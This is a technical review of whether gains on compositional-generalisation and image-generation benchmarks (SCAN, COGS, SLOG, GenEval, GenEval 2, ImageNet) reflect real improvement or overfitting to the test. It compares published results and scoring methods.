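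The CFQ result needs more caution, because CGPS assumes that each word of the output comes from a word of the input. SPARQL has words such as SELECT that correspond to nothing in the question, so Furrer and colleagues had to add dummy words to every question. This workaround may have caused some of the loss, though the fact that CGPS needed it is also a sign that its design closely fits SCAN.

The two T5-small rows compare the same model with and without pretraining. Pretraining added 83 points on "add jump" but only 6 on SCAN's MCD splits and 7 on CFQ. On the split that reserves the longest commands for the test, it lowered accuracy from 19.4% to 10.9%. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute one word for a similar one. This gain carries over to the MCD splits and CFQ, but it is much smaller there than on "add jump".

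### Questions written by people

Programs generated the examples in both SCAN and CFQ. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) tested methods developed for SCAN on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography written by people. One of these methods, CGPS, got 62.1% right on GeoQuery's standard split, compared with 92.9% for T5-base.

That comparison favours T5, which had already been trained on a great deal of English text. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) provide a better baseline in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, where they trained ordinary networks from scratch on the same GeoQuery splits. The two teams' T5 scores differ by no more than 4 points on any split, so their results should be roughly comparable.

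| Model | SCAN, "add jump" | GeoQuery, standard | New query patterns | Longer queries | High compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPS | 98.8 | 62.1 | 32.8 | 9.3 | 32.3 |
| LSTM | 0.4 | 74.0 | 46.5 | 18.5 | 35.8 |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 82.3 | 56.7 | 22.0 | 37.9 |
| T5-base | 99.5 | 92.9 | 87.0 | 39.1 | 54.3 |

CGPS scored below an ordinary LSTM on all four GeoQuery splits, although the difference in the last column could be chance, since that split has only 440 test questions. It scored lower even on the standard split, which was not designed to hold back any combinations. The mechanism that nearly solved "add jump" seems to have made the model worse at ordinary questions.

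Shaw and colleagues' own method, NQG, failed in a different way. It searches for the smallest grammar that explains the training examples and uses that grammar to translate. NQG scored 100% on every SCAN split they tried, including the MCD splits, and 76.8% on standard GeoQuery. On Spider, a set of human-written questions with queries in the database language SQL, it never scored above 1.3%. It gave an answer for only 1.5% of the questions in Spider's random split, though 87.5% of those answers were correct. NQG needs pieces of the question to line up with pieces of the query, which they often don't do in SQL.

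A method that gives no answer when its assumptions fail can still be useful. Shaw and colleagues combined NQG with T5, which answers whenever the grammar produces no output. The combination kept the perfect SCAN scores and raised T5-base from 39.1% to 52.2% on GeoQuery's longer queries. It gained about 2 points on each of the tests of new patterns and high compound divergence, but did not improve results on Spider.

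### A SCAN gain that partly carried over to translation

Chaabouni and colleagues gave a Transformer a gate that can weaken the output of its attention layers, and let the model learn how much to favour nearby words. These changes raised accuracy on "add jump" from 3.4% to 43.0%. They made almost no difference on German-to-English translation, for which there is plenty of training data. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, went from 34.64 to 34.66.

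The modified model did better where data was scarce. Its BLEU scores for translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala were 4 to 13% higher, but the absolute gains were small. The largest was for English-to-Nepali, which rose from 4.43 to 5.01.

Chaabouni and colleagues also built a test closer to "add jump". Some French adjectives come before the noun and others after it. In their training data, "response" occurred only with "specific", which follows the noun in French, and the test included "new response", where the adjective comes first. The modified model got both the noun and the adjective right 14% more often, in relative terms, than the ordinary Transformer.

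These gains come from one of four variants. Chaabouni and colleagues picked it because it did not harm German-to-English translation. Another variant replaced attention altogether and reached 25.7% on "add jump", but its accuracy on SCAN's "around right" split fell from 97.6% to 38.4%, and it lost 1.2 BLEU points on German. If they had judged by "add jump" alone, they would have counted that variant as a clear improvement. They call this danger "SCAN overfitting" and conclude that SCAN is useful as long as developers also check that ordinary performance holds up.

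### COGS and SLOG

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved to sentences that look more like ordinary English. The model translates each sentence into a logical form. For "A cat rolled Lina" the answer is

cat(x1) AND roll.agent(x2, x1) AND roll.theme(x2, Lina)

which means that there is a cat, and that it is the one rolling Lina. The numbers give the position of each word in the sentence, counted from zero.

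The test sentences cover 21 kinds of generalisation. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where the model has not seen it before. For example, a model that has seen "dog" only as an object has to interpret "The dog ran". The other three are structural, meaning that the structure itself is new. In one of these, training includes sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the test includes sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where "on the table" modifies the subject rather than the object. The other two nest clauses or prepositional phrases more deeply than in training.

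*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) argued that this imbalance made models look better than they were. It has 17 structural cases, 14 of them new, with 1,000 test sentences each. Some put modifiers in new positions. Others use relative clauses or questions with an unfamiliar gap. For example, a model that has seen only simpler questions, such as "What did Emma see?", is tested on "Who did Noah give the cake to?"

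SLOG also separates depth from length. The training set has phrases nested up to two deep and phrases nested four deep, while the test set has depths of three and of five to twelve. If a model gets depth three right and depth five wrong, unseen depth alone doesn't explain its errors. The table shows some of the results, which Wei (2026) reproduces in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*. LLaMA is a language model that Meta released in 2023. The AM-Parser predicts a grammatical type for each word and combines the types by hand-written rules.

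| SLOG case | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases nested 3 deep | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Prepositional phrases nested 5–12 deep | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| Clauses nested in the middle of others, 3 deep | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100.0 |
| Clauses nested in the middle of others, 5–12 deep | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |
| Relative clause missing its indirect object | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
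| All 17 cases | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 |

T5 scores about 83% on COGS but 40.6% on SLOG because SLOG leaves out the lexical items. On COGS, T5 scores 97% on those items and 0%, 0% and 9% on the three structural cases. SLOG includes versions of the same three cases, and T5 scores 1%, 5% and 17% on them, so it does no worse on the cases the two tests share. The lower average is therefore not benchmark overfitting in the sense of a gain that disappears. Readers of the COGS average had credited T5 with a structural ability that its scores on the structural cases never showed.

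The AM-Parser scores close to 100% on COGS, and *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser* (Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller, 2022) describes it as having solved that test. On SLOG it handles even the deepest nesting, but it scores zero on relative clauses such as "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", because its rules cannot express them. It did well on COGS because that test happened to contain few constructions that the rules don't cover. Nobody tuned the parser to COGS, since its rules date from 2018, before COGS existed, and it also does well on naturally occurring language.

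Wei's own system uses no hand-written rules for combining words and scores 67.3% on SLOG, with 100% on 11 of the 17 cases. It learns to assign each word one of 24 grammatical types. Twenty of these cover everything in COGS, and Wei added the other four for SLOG's relative clauses and questions. Its SLOG score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a construction found in neither test.

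Wei also found that averages within a single case can be misleading. The system scored 41.4% on questions with modified nouns, but it got every question right in six of the ten patterns and every question wrong in the other four. Wei attributes the failures to the training data containing no questions, but that can't be quite right, because Li and colleagues list simple questions among SLOG's training sentences.

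### When the notation is part of the difficulty

Almost every model in the early work on COGS scored zero on sentences like "The cake on the table burned." In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) suspected that the models were failing at the notation as well as the meaning. Logical forms that differ only in their variable names mean the same thing, but COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly.

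Some of the difficulty in COGS came from trivial formatting. COGS writes each variable as an "x", an underscore and a number. When Wu and colleagues removed the "x" and the underscore, which carry no meaning, a Transformer's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences like "James rolled Paula", where "Paula" had appeared in training only as a word on its own.

A less obvious problem affected deep nesting, which makes sentences longer and so requires higher variable numbers. A model trained on numbers up to 47 has learned nothing about 48. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones, which introduced the higher numbers without deeper nesting. Small networks trained from scratch then did far better on deep nesting than any previously published model. The best earlier scores were 25% for clauses and 35% for prepositional phrases.

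For modified subjects, the models had learned a false pattern from the numbering. Phrases like "on the plate" always came late in the training sentences, so the models had only seen them with high numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some of these phrases to the front of the sentence and added "um" in places to shift the numbering. Accuracy rose from zero to 8.7% for an LSTM and 20.5% for a Transformer. Adding subjects with another kind of modifier, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", raised accuracy to as high as 88.7% for the LSTM and 82.7% for the Transformer. But the models could also learn from those sentences that a subject can have a modifier, so the larger gains are not due to notation alone.

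The original test may have been unfair. A learner that has seen modifiers like "on the table" only on objects might reasonably conclude that they belong only there, since many languages treat subjects and objects differently. Li and colleagues took account of this in SLOG by adding 200 free-standing phrases, such as "the cat on the table", to the training data. They also ignored variable names in scoring. T5 still scored only 0.8% on modified subjects.

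Wu and colleagues combined their changes in a new benchmark, ReCOGS, which uses random variable numbers and accepts any answer with the right meaning. Models no longer score zero on any part of it, but on modified subjects the LSTM gets only 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Both models did better when Wu and colleagues restored the old numbering, so numbering variables by word position had inflated their scores on some sentences while making others impossible.

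### Do the tests rank models in the same order?

The cases so far each concern one method or one pair of tests. Sun, Williams and Hupkes made a broader comparison, training six models on 18 splits of four datasets. The models were the pretrained models T5 and BART, two LSTMs, a Transformer trained from scratch, and Neural-BTG, which has a built-in grammar. Eight of the splits came from SCAN, two from COGS, and four each from GeoQuery and Spider.

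They measured how far two splits agree by their concurrence, the correlation between the scores that the models obtain on each. They used Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the models. Six models form 15 pairs, and when there are no ties

τ = (pairs in the same order on both splits − pairs in opposite orders) / 15

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

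The mean concurrence between different splits was 0.22. To see how much of the disagreement was noise, Sun and colleagues compared each split with itself, using training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and got 0.76. They set the threshold for high agreement at 0.7, and only 10 of the 153 pairs reached it. Several of those ten paired a compositional split with a random one, which suggests that the rankings partly reflect how good the models are in general.

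Looking for the reason, Sun and colleagues found that concurrence was somewhat higher between splits of the same dataset (0.38) than between splits of different datasets that hold back the same kind of thing, such as longer sequences (0.32). The difference is small, but one would expect the opposite if each kind of split measured a distinct ability. In a separate comparison of length splits across all four datasets, concurrence averaged only 0.16.

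Splits of human-written datasets agreed with each other much better (0.54) than splits of generated datasets did (0.22), and agreement was lowest between the two kinds (0.19). Human authorship may not fully explain the higher agreement, because the two human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, both involve turning questions into database queries, and Sun and colleagues used the same four kinds of split for both.

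Familiar words also affect the rankings. When Sun and colleagues replaced some of the words with invented ones, only the pretrained models lost a lot of accuracy. Part of the advantage of T5 and BART therefore came from pretraining on text that contained the original words, although random letter strings may also be hard for pretrained models for other reasons. The new rankings agreed only moderately with the originals, with concurrences from 0.23 to 0.69.

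Six models are very few for such a study, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes τ by 0.13. If the rankings were unrelated, τ would exceed 0.7 for about 3% of pairs, or roughly four of the 153. This comparison is only approximate because the published figures are averages over several training runs, but ten high pairs are not many more than chance might give.

Rankings also leave out the size of differences. On "add jump", T5 scored 95.0% and the other five models scored between 0.0% and 0.4%. The order of those five means almost nothing, but they make up 10 of the 15 pairs of models. Sun and colleagues checked whether very easy or very hard splits had lower concurrence and found no relation. But their check used the average score of each pair of splits, which can look moderate when one model succeeds and the rest fail, as on "add jump".

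Even if measured perfectly, disagreement between two tests would not prove overfitting, because the tests may require different abilities or one may use words that some models know better. Showing overfitting requires results for a model before and after the change that raised its score. Sun and colleagues compared finished models that had been prepared differently, and they left out the methods with the highest SCAN scores as too specialised. The results for CGPS are therefore better evidence of overfitting than the figure of 0.22, although they concern only one method.

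### Which failures remain

Pretraining had largely solved "add jump" by 2020, and newer methods have solved the rest of SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% for a model trained on randomly generated grammars rather than SCAN's own commands. In the same paper, transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer commands and new sentence patterns. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), many methods with near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS depend on extra generated data or on new architectures that nobody has shown to work at scale outside these tests.

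SLOG is still the usual test of new structures, and most of the improvement on T5's 40.6% has come from systems with some grammar built into their design. Extra pretraining can also help. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) first trained T5 to change the structure of sentences, and two versions of the method gained 8 and 14 points on sentences with the most deeply nested clauses. The T5 and LLaMA models tested on SLOG are now several generations old, so their scores can't show how a current large model would do.

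*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025), a newer test, gives some evidence on large language models. It uses questions whose parts the model has already seen. For example, a model that has seen "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and a question about the parent of Malia Obama should be able to handle a question that joins the two conditions. The answer is again a SPARQL query. The score is F1, which combines the share of returned results that are correct with the share of correct results that the query returned, on a scale from 0 to 1.

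There are three sets of 2,803 questions. In the easiest, the examples for prompting or fine-tuning contain up to 75% of the connections in the full questions, and in the other two up to 50% and 25%. Scores fell from 0.45 on the easiest set to 0.26 and 0.09 on the others. Longer test questions can't explain the decline, because all three sets include the largest questions and the harder sets add smaller ones. When Schmidt and colleagues put every part the model needed into the prompt, F1 still did not exceed 0.57 on the easiest set. These models, from 2025 or earlier, therefore had trouble joining the parts even when the prompt contained all of them.

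## Does training for GenEval improve image generation on GenEval 2?

An image generator draws a scene from a sentence. To test the generator's compositionality, a program checks whether the picture matches the sentence. Developers can also use this check in training, by rewarding the generator for pictures that pass. The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open generator from Stability AI. This training raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. On the successor test, GenEval 2, its score for a single picture rose from 0.180 to 0.235, but its score for the best of 128 pictures fell.

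### How GenEval checks a picture

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) made the 553 prompts in *GENEVAL* by filling six templates with random words. Each prompt describes one object, two objects, two to four objects of one kind, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given relative position, or two objects, each in a given colour. The objects are the 80 kinds labelled in COCO, because most object detectors are trained on those labels.

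GenEval uses Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO, to outline the objects in a picture. A program then counts the objects and compares their positions. To check colour, it cuts out one object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to choose among the colour names. CLIP often fails to match colours to objects in a whole scene, but here it only has to name the colour of one object at a time. A picture passes if it matches everything in the prompt, and the overall score is the average of the pass rates in the six categories.

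On 1,200 images, the check agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. It had trouble with objects that have holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art, which looks different from the photographs the detector learned from.

### How Flow-GRPO trains on the scorer

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this check as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely.

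Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over 40 steps. The starting noise normally determines the result, so Liu and colleagues added fresh noise at each step to let the model try different routes. For each prompt, the model draws a group of pictures. If picture i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

advantage(i) = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

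Training makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and those that led to below-average ones less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

The reward gives partial credit. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the picture has two, the reward is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. For colour and position, a picture gets part of the reward for having the right objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

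Liu and colleagues generated the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed all the test prompts, including versions that named the same two objects in the opposite order. In *UniRL-Zero*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure with another generator and used 50,000 prompts. Liu and colleagues also gave more weight to the skills the model was weakest at on GenEval. For every seven prompts about position, they used five about counting, three about two coloured objects, and none about single objects.

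| GenEval category | Example | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | a photo of a bench | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | a photo of a bench and a bear | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | a photo of four giraffes | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colour | a photo of a brown giraffe | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | a photo of a bench left of a bear | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Two coloured objects | a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign | 0.52 | 0.86 |
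| Overall | | 0.63 | 0.95 |

NegCLIP's hard-negative training used the same caption-editing rules as ARO. Flow-GRPO's training overlaps even more with its test, GenEval, because it uses the same templates, kinds of object and scorer. The model can therefore raise its score by drawing scenes more accurately or by drawing objects in whatever way the scorer's object detector recognises most easily.

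A high GenEval score also doesn't guarantee a good picture. When Liu and colleagues trained without the penalty, the model still scored 0.95 on GenEval, but an automatic rating of its image quality on other prompts fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the rating fell only to 4.01.

### What GenEval 2 changes

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) builds its prompts from templates, as GenEval did, but makes them longer. Each object, attribute, number and relation in a prompt counts as one element, while "a" and "and" don't count. "Two metal toys" has three elements, and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. The benchmark has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten elements. Counted the same way, GenEval's prompts have one to four elements, and none of them combines a number with a colour or a position.

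The vocabulary is also wider. Half of the 40 objects are not in COCO, the attributes include materials and patterns, the numbers go up to seven, and the relations include "behind" and verbs such as "chasing".

To score a picture, a method called Soft-TIFA asks one question about each element. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, answers the questions from the picture. Let pᵢ be the probability that it gives to the right answer for element i, out of n elements. Soft-TIFA then takes either of two averages:

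arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

geometric mean = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean falls more than the arithmetic mean when a single element is missing. For example, if a prompt has five elements, with probabilities of 0.95 for four of them and 0.05 for the fifth, the arithmetic mean is 0.77 and the geometric mean is 0.53. Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean to measure whether a picture matches the whole prompt, and all the Soft-TIFA scores below are geometric means. When a picture that people had judged correct was compared with one they had judged wrong, the correct one had the higher score 94.5% of the time.

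One can't directly compare a gain of 32 points on GenEval with a gain of 5.5 points on GenEval 2, because GenEval's score is a pass rate and GenEval 2's Soft-TIFA score isn't. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger version of the same generator, has a Soft-TIFA score of 22.8%, but people judged only 14.3% of its pictures to be entirely right.

Scores on GenEval 2 are also low partly because longer prompts give a generator more elements to get wrong. Qwen-Image, using prompts that a language model had expanded, had the best result from human judges. It got 85.3% of individual elements right but only 35.8% of prompts entirely right. If its errors on elements were independent, it would get about 38% of prompts entirely right, close to the actual figure.

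### One picture or the best of 128

Wang and Ying (*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, 2026) tested the released Flow-GRPO model and several others on GenEval 2. They generated 128 pictures per prompt and calculated the expected score of the best picture out of N, for different values of N. This score matters in practice because a user can generate many pictures and let a program choose one.

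The table also includes GRPO-Guard, a variant of Flow-GRPO meant to prevent excessive optimisation of the reward, and QUPO, Wang and Ying's own method.

| Model | GenEval | GenEval 2, one picture | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.498 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO (released model) | 0.95 | 0.235 | 0.373 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
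| GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.240 | 0.364 | 0.488 | 0.545 | 0.644 |
| QUPO | 0.88 | 0.229 | 0.384 | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.700 |

With one picture, Flow-GRPO improves the score by 0.055, but the advantage shrinks as the number of pictures grows. The untrained model is slightly ahead at 32 pictures and leads by 0.019 at 128. Both figures come from GenEval 2, so this loss doesn't depend on how its scale compares with GenEval's.

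Wang and Ying explain the reversal with quantiles. For a given prompt, let Q(u) be the score that a share u of the model's pictures do not exceed. Q(0.5) is the median score, and only 1% of pictures score higher than Q(0.99). Let ΔQ(u) be the trained model's quantile minus the untrained model's, averaged over all prompts. Then

gain with N pictures = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

The factor N · u^(N−1) describes where the best of N pictures is likely to rank among all the pictures the model could draw. With one picture, the factor is 1 everywhere, so every part of the distribution counts equally. With 128 pictures, the top 1% of the distribution gets 72% of the weight. Flow-GRPO improved the model's typical pictures but made its rare best ones worse, so ΔQ is negative near the top and the gain becomes a loss when N is large.

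For example, suppose that before training, a model has a 5% chance of drawing any given prompt correctly on each attempt. If it draws 128 pictures for a prompt, at least one will almost certainly be correct. After training, it draws 30% of the prompts correctly every time and never draws the rest correctly. Its success rate with one picture has risen from 5% to 30%, but its success rate with 128 pictures has fallen from almost 100% to 30%.

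The untrained model's pictures were more varied, at 0.698 on a measure of the visual difference between pictures for the same prompt, compared with 0.576 after Flow-GRPO training. Variety alone doesn't decide the result, though, because QUPO's pictures were also less varied (0.645), yet QUPO had a higher score than the untrained model with 128 pictures.

### Are the templates to blame?

Most of the reversal seems to come from Flow-GRPO's objective, which is based only on the average picture, rather than from overfitting to GenEval. QUPO trains on the same prompts with the same scorer, but it turns rewards into advantages differently. It credits a picture for how much it raises the expected best score in sets of up to 16 pictures, so a rare success counts for more. That change was enough to keep the model ahead of its untrained version with 128 pictures, so the templates and the scorer don't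 make the loss inevitable.

Overlong training doesn't explain the loss either. Wang and Ying also trained a Flow-GRPO model themselves and tested it at two points. When its GenEval score was 0.88, it scored 0.204 on GenEval 2 with one picture and 0.632 with the best of 128. By the end of training, its GenEval score had risen to 0.91 and its GenEval 2 scores to 0.219 and 0.647. If the model had been learning tricks that worked only on GenEval, its GenEval 2 scores should have stalled or fallen.

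Splitting GenEval 2 by prompt length gives better evidence that the gain depends on GenEval's prompts. On prompts with three or four elements, about as many as the longest GenEval prompts, Flow-GRPO and three similar methods clearly improved the score for one picture. On prompts with nine or ten elements, they hardly changed it, and with 128 pictures all four did worse than the untrained model. The untrained model draws almost none of the long prompts correctly, which could partly explain the lack of improvement. But it can't explain the losses with 128 pictures, which show that the untrained model could sometimes draw those scenes better.

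Another comparison in Wang and Ying's results makes the training look less effective than the matched baselines do. Most generators use guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt on the picture. DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement-learning method, trains and generates without guidance. It raised the model's GenEval score from 0.23 to 0.95 and its GenEval 2 score for one picture from 0.100 to 0.183. But with guidance switched on, the untrained model scores 0.180 on GenEval 2, almost the same as the trained model, even though it scores only 0.63 on GenEval.

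The results on ConceptMix, another compositional benchmark, follow the same pattern. Its 2,100 prompts combine objects with other requirements, such as a graffiti style. With one picture, Flow-GRPO scored 0.455 and the untrained model 0.411. The untrained model was slightly ahead with eight pictures and led by 0.854 to 0.823 with 128. QUPO scored 0.458 with one picture and 0.856 with 128.

In these experiments, the same judge picked the best picture and graded it, so a model with more varied pictures had more chances to produce one that the judge overrated. Wang and Ying therefore repeated the GenEval 2 test using one vision-language model to choose the picture and another to grade it, and the untrained model still overtook Flow-GRPO. The reversal also appeared in Bagel, a model that both interprets and generates images. Training for GenEval raised Bagel's GenEval score from 0.74 to 0.85,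 but its GenEval 2 score for the best of 64 pictures fell from 0.717 to 0.689.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. When the task was to write specified text in the picture, the trained models' advantage shrank with more attempts but never disappeared. When the reward was a prediction of which picture people would prefer, the advantage stayed about the same.

### When the scorer is out of date

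A GenEval score can also mislead when nobody has trained for the test. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures that eight generators made from GenEval prompts. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022), the automatic score was 44.8% and the human score 42.5%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025), they were 75.4% and 93.1%. They call this growing gap benchmark drift. The automatic scorer stayed the same while the pictures changed, until its scores were no longer reliable.

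The detector learned to recognise dining tables from COCO photographs, which usually show them from above with chairs or people around them. It recognised the table in Stable Diffusion 2.1's image but labelled the one in Bagel's image as a bench. The position check also gives the wrong result for a suitcase under a table, because the outlines of the two objects overlap too much.

Drift and training on the scorer distort a ranking in opposite directions. Drift lowers the scores of good general models whose pictures are unlike the detector's training images, while a model trained on the detector's scores can learn to draw objects in a form that the detector recognizes. The table below combines the scores from Kamath and colleagues with those from Wang and Ying for the two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. All figures are percentages, based on one picture per unexpanded prompt.

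| Model | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, people | GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 63 | – | 18.0 |
| The same with Flow-GRPO | 95 | – | 23.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 22.8 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 44.6 |

On GenEval, the Flow-GRPO model beats Gemini by almost 20 points. On GenEval 2, it scores about half as high as Gemini and roughly the same as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Bagel. The comparison across the two studies is approximate, but differences in procedure are unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points.

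Drift might also explain a small part of Flow-GRPO's gain on GenEval. The automatic check scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 7.4 points lower than people did, and an earlier medium-sized version 5.4 points lower. If it underrated Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by a similar amount, Flow-GRPO could have gained 5 to 7 of its 32 points by learning to suit the detector, without making the pictures any more accurate. Testing this would require people to judge Flow-GRPO's pictures.

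GenEval 2 may also drift away from human judgment. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's vision-language model as the judge. When they asked for a single verdict on whether an image matched the whole prompt, each judge agreed less well with people about images from generators released after it. Asking about one element of the prompt at a time reduced this decline, but the researchers warn that the decline could return as generators change further.

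### Evidence that the gains carry over

A November 2026 study seems at first to contradict the idea that gains on GenEval are narrow. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium several times, each time with a different reward model, a network that scores how good a picture is for a prompt. They tested each version on GenEval and on T2I-CompBench, an older benchmark of compositional image generation. Their own reward model, which was trained to choose between a right and a wrong caption for the same image, produced the generator with the highest score on GenEval and the highest average on T2I-CompBench.

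This is weak evidence about training for GenEval. Su and colleagues took their training prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real users' requests, and did not use GenEval's scorer as the reward, so their models had little chance to overfit to GenEval. In discussing T2I-CompBench, they compare the trained models only with each other, not with the untrained model. The agreement between the two tests therefore shows which reward model was better, but not how much of any gain over the untrained model carried over.

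Liu and colleagues provide the missing comparison by testing the model on T2I-CompBench++ before and after Flow-GRPO training. T2I-CompBench++ is an extended version of T2I-CompBench, with different kinds of objects and relations from GenEval's. The table also includes Janus-Pro-7B, an image generator from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Test | Janus-Pro-7B | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | The same with Flow-GRPO |
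|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| T2I-CompBench++: colour | 0.515 | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.332 | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.407 | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in two dimensions | 0.157 | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in three dimensions | 0.275 | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number | 0.441 | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.314 | 0.315 | 0.320 |

Flow-GRPO improved six of the seven scores and almost doubled the score for two-dimensional position, the skill with the largest share of the training prompts. Shape and three-dimensional position improved less, but GenEval tests neither, so training on its exact categories can't fully explain the gains.

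Liu and colleagues also trained a version on only 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, where its GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Training on prompts for two to four objects raised accuracy on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. These gains can't come from memorising objects and numbers, but they may still depend on how GenEval words and scores its prompts, because both tests use its templates and scorer. The T2I-CompBench++ results are stronger evidence of generalisation because the prompts are different. That benchmark's usual scorer for position and number is also an object detector, though not the one that Flow-GRPO trained on.

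These results fit with those of Wang and Ying better than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both teams found that training improved the model's results on unfamiliar prompts when it made a single picture. Liu and colleagues did not report results for the best of many pictures on T2I-CompBench++, so the loss that Wang and Ying found could have occurred there too. Flow-GRPO evidently taught the model something general about placing and counting objects, but the model hardly improved on the longest prompts and lost some of its rare successes.

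Janus-Pro's results are a reason not to use GenEval to rank different models. It beats the untrained Stable Diffusion model by 17 points on GenEval but scores lower in every category of T2I-CompBench++. The contrast is greatest for position, where Janus-Pro leads 0.79 to 0.24 on GenEval but trails 0.157 to 0.285 on T2I-CompBench++. We can't tell from these scores alone whether Janus-Pro's training, the scorers or the prompts caused the disagreement.

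Developers have since begun to train for GenEval 2 as well. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Qwen-Image-2.1 on automatic critiques of its own pictures, and its GenEval 2 score for one picture rose from 13.3% to 40.4%. They trained separately for GenEval and GenEval 2, so their results don't show whether a gain on one carries over to the other.

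## How can overfitting be told apart from a harder test?

A training method can gain 26 points on one test and only 5 on its successor without having overfitted to the first. There are at least five other possible explanations:

- Less room to improve: a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points.
- A stricter scoring rule: the successor may require several correct comparisons per item where the first test required one.
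- Sampling error: on a few hundred items, luck can add or remove several points.
- Different subject matter: the successor may contain objects or words that the model rarely met in training.
- A harder version of the same skill: the successor may need the same ability, but more of it.

Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP with swapped hard negatives and measured roughly those two gains, the first on swapped captions made by the old rules and the second on SugarCrepe's swaps. Their experiment held enough constant that we can check the explanations one at a time.

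### ImageNet: lower scores, same ranking

Object recognition has a well-documented case of a successor test set that was mostly just harder. Developers had compared and tuned their models on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so many people expected the models to be overfitted to those images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected photographs from the same photo-sharing site, had crowd workers check the labels, and sampled 10,000 new images. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. The model that had been best on the original images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

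The ranking of the models hardly changed, though, and a straight line described the scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning had produced overfitting, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, and this slope would have been below 1. The warning sign of overfitting is therefore an improvement that fails to carry over, not a lower score on the successor in itself.

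The drop depended on which images Recht and colleagues chose. They made three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, selecting images by the share of crowd workers who had accepted each label. That share averaged 73%, 85% and 93% in the three sets, and accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively from the original test.

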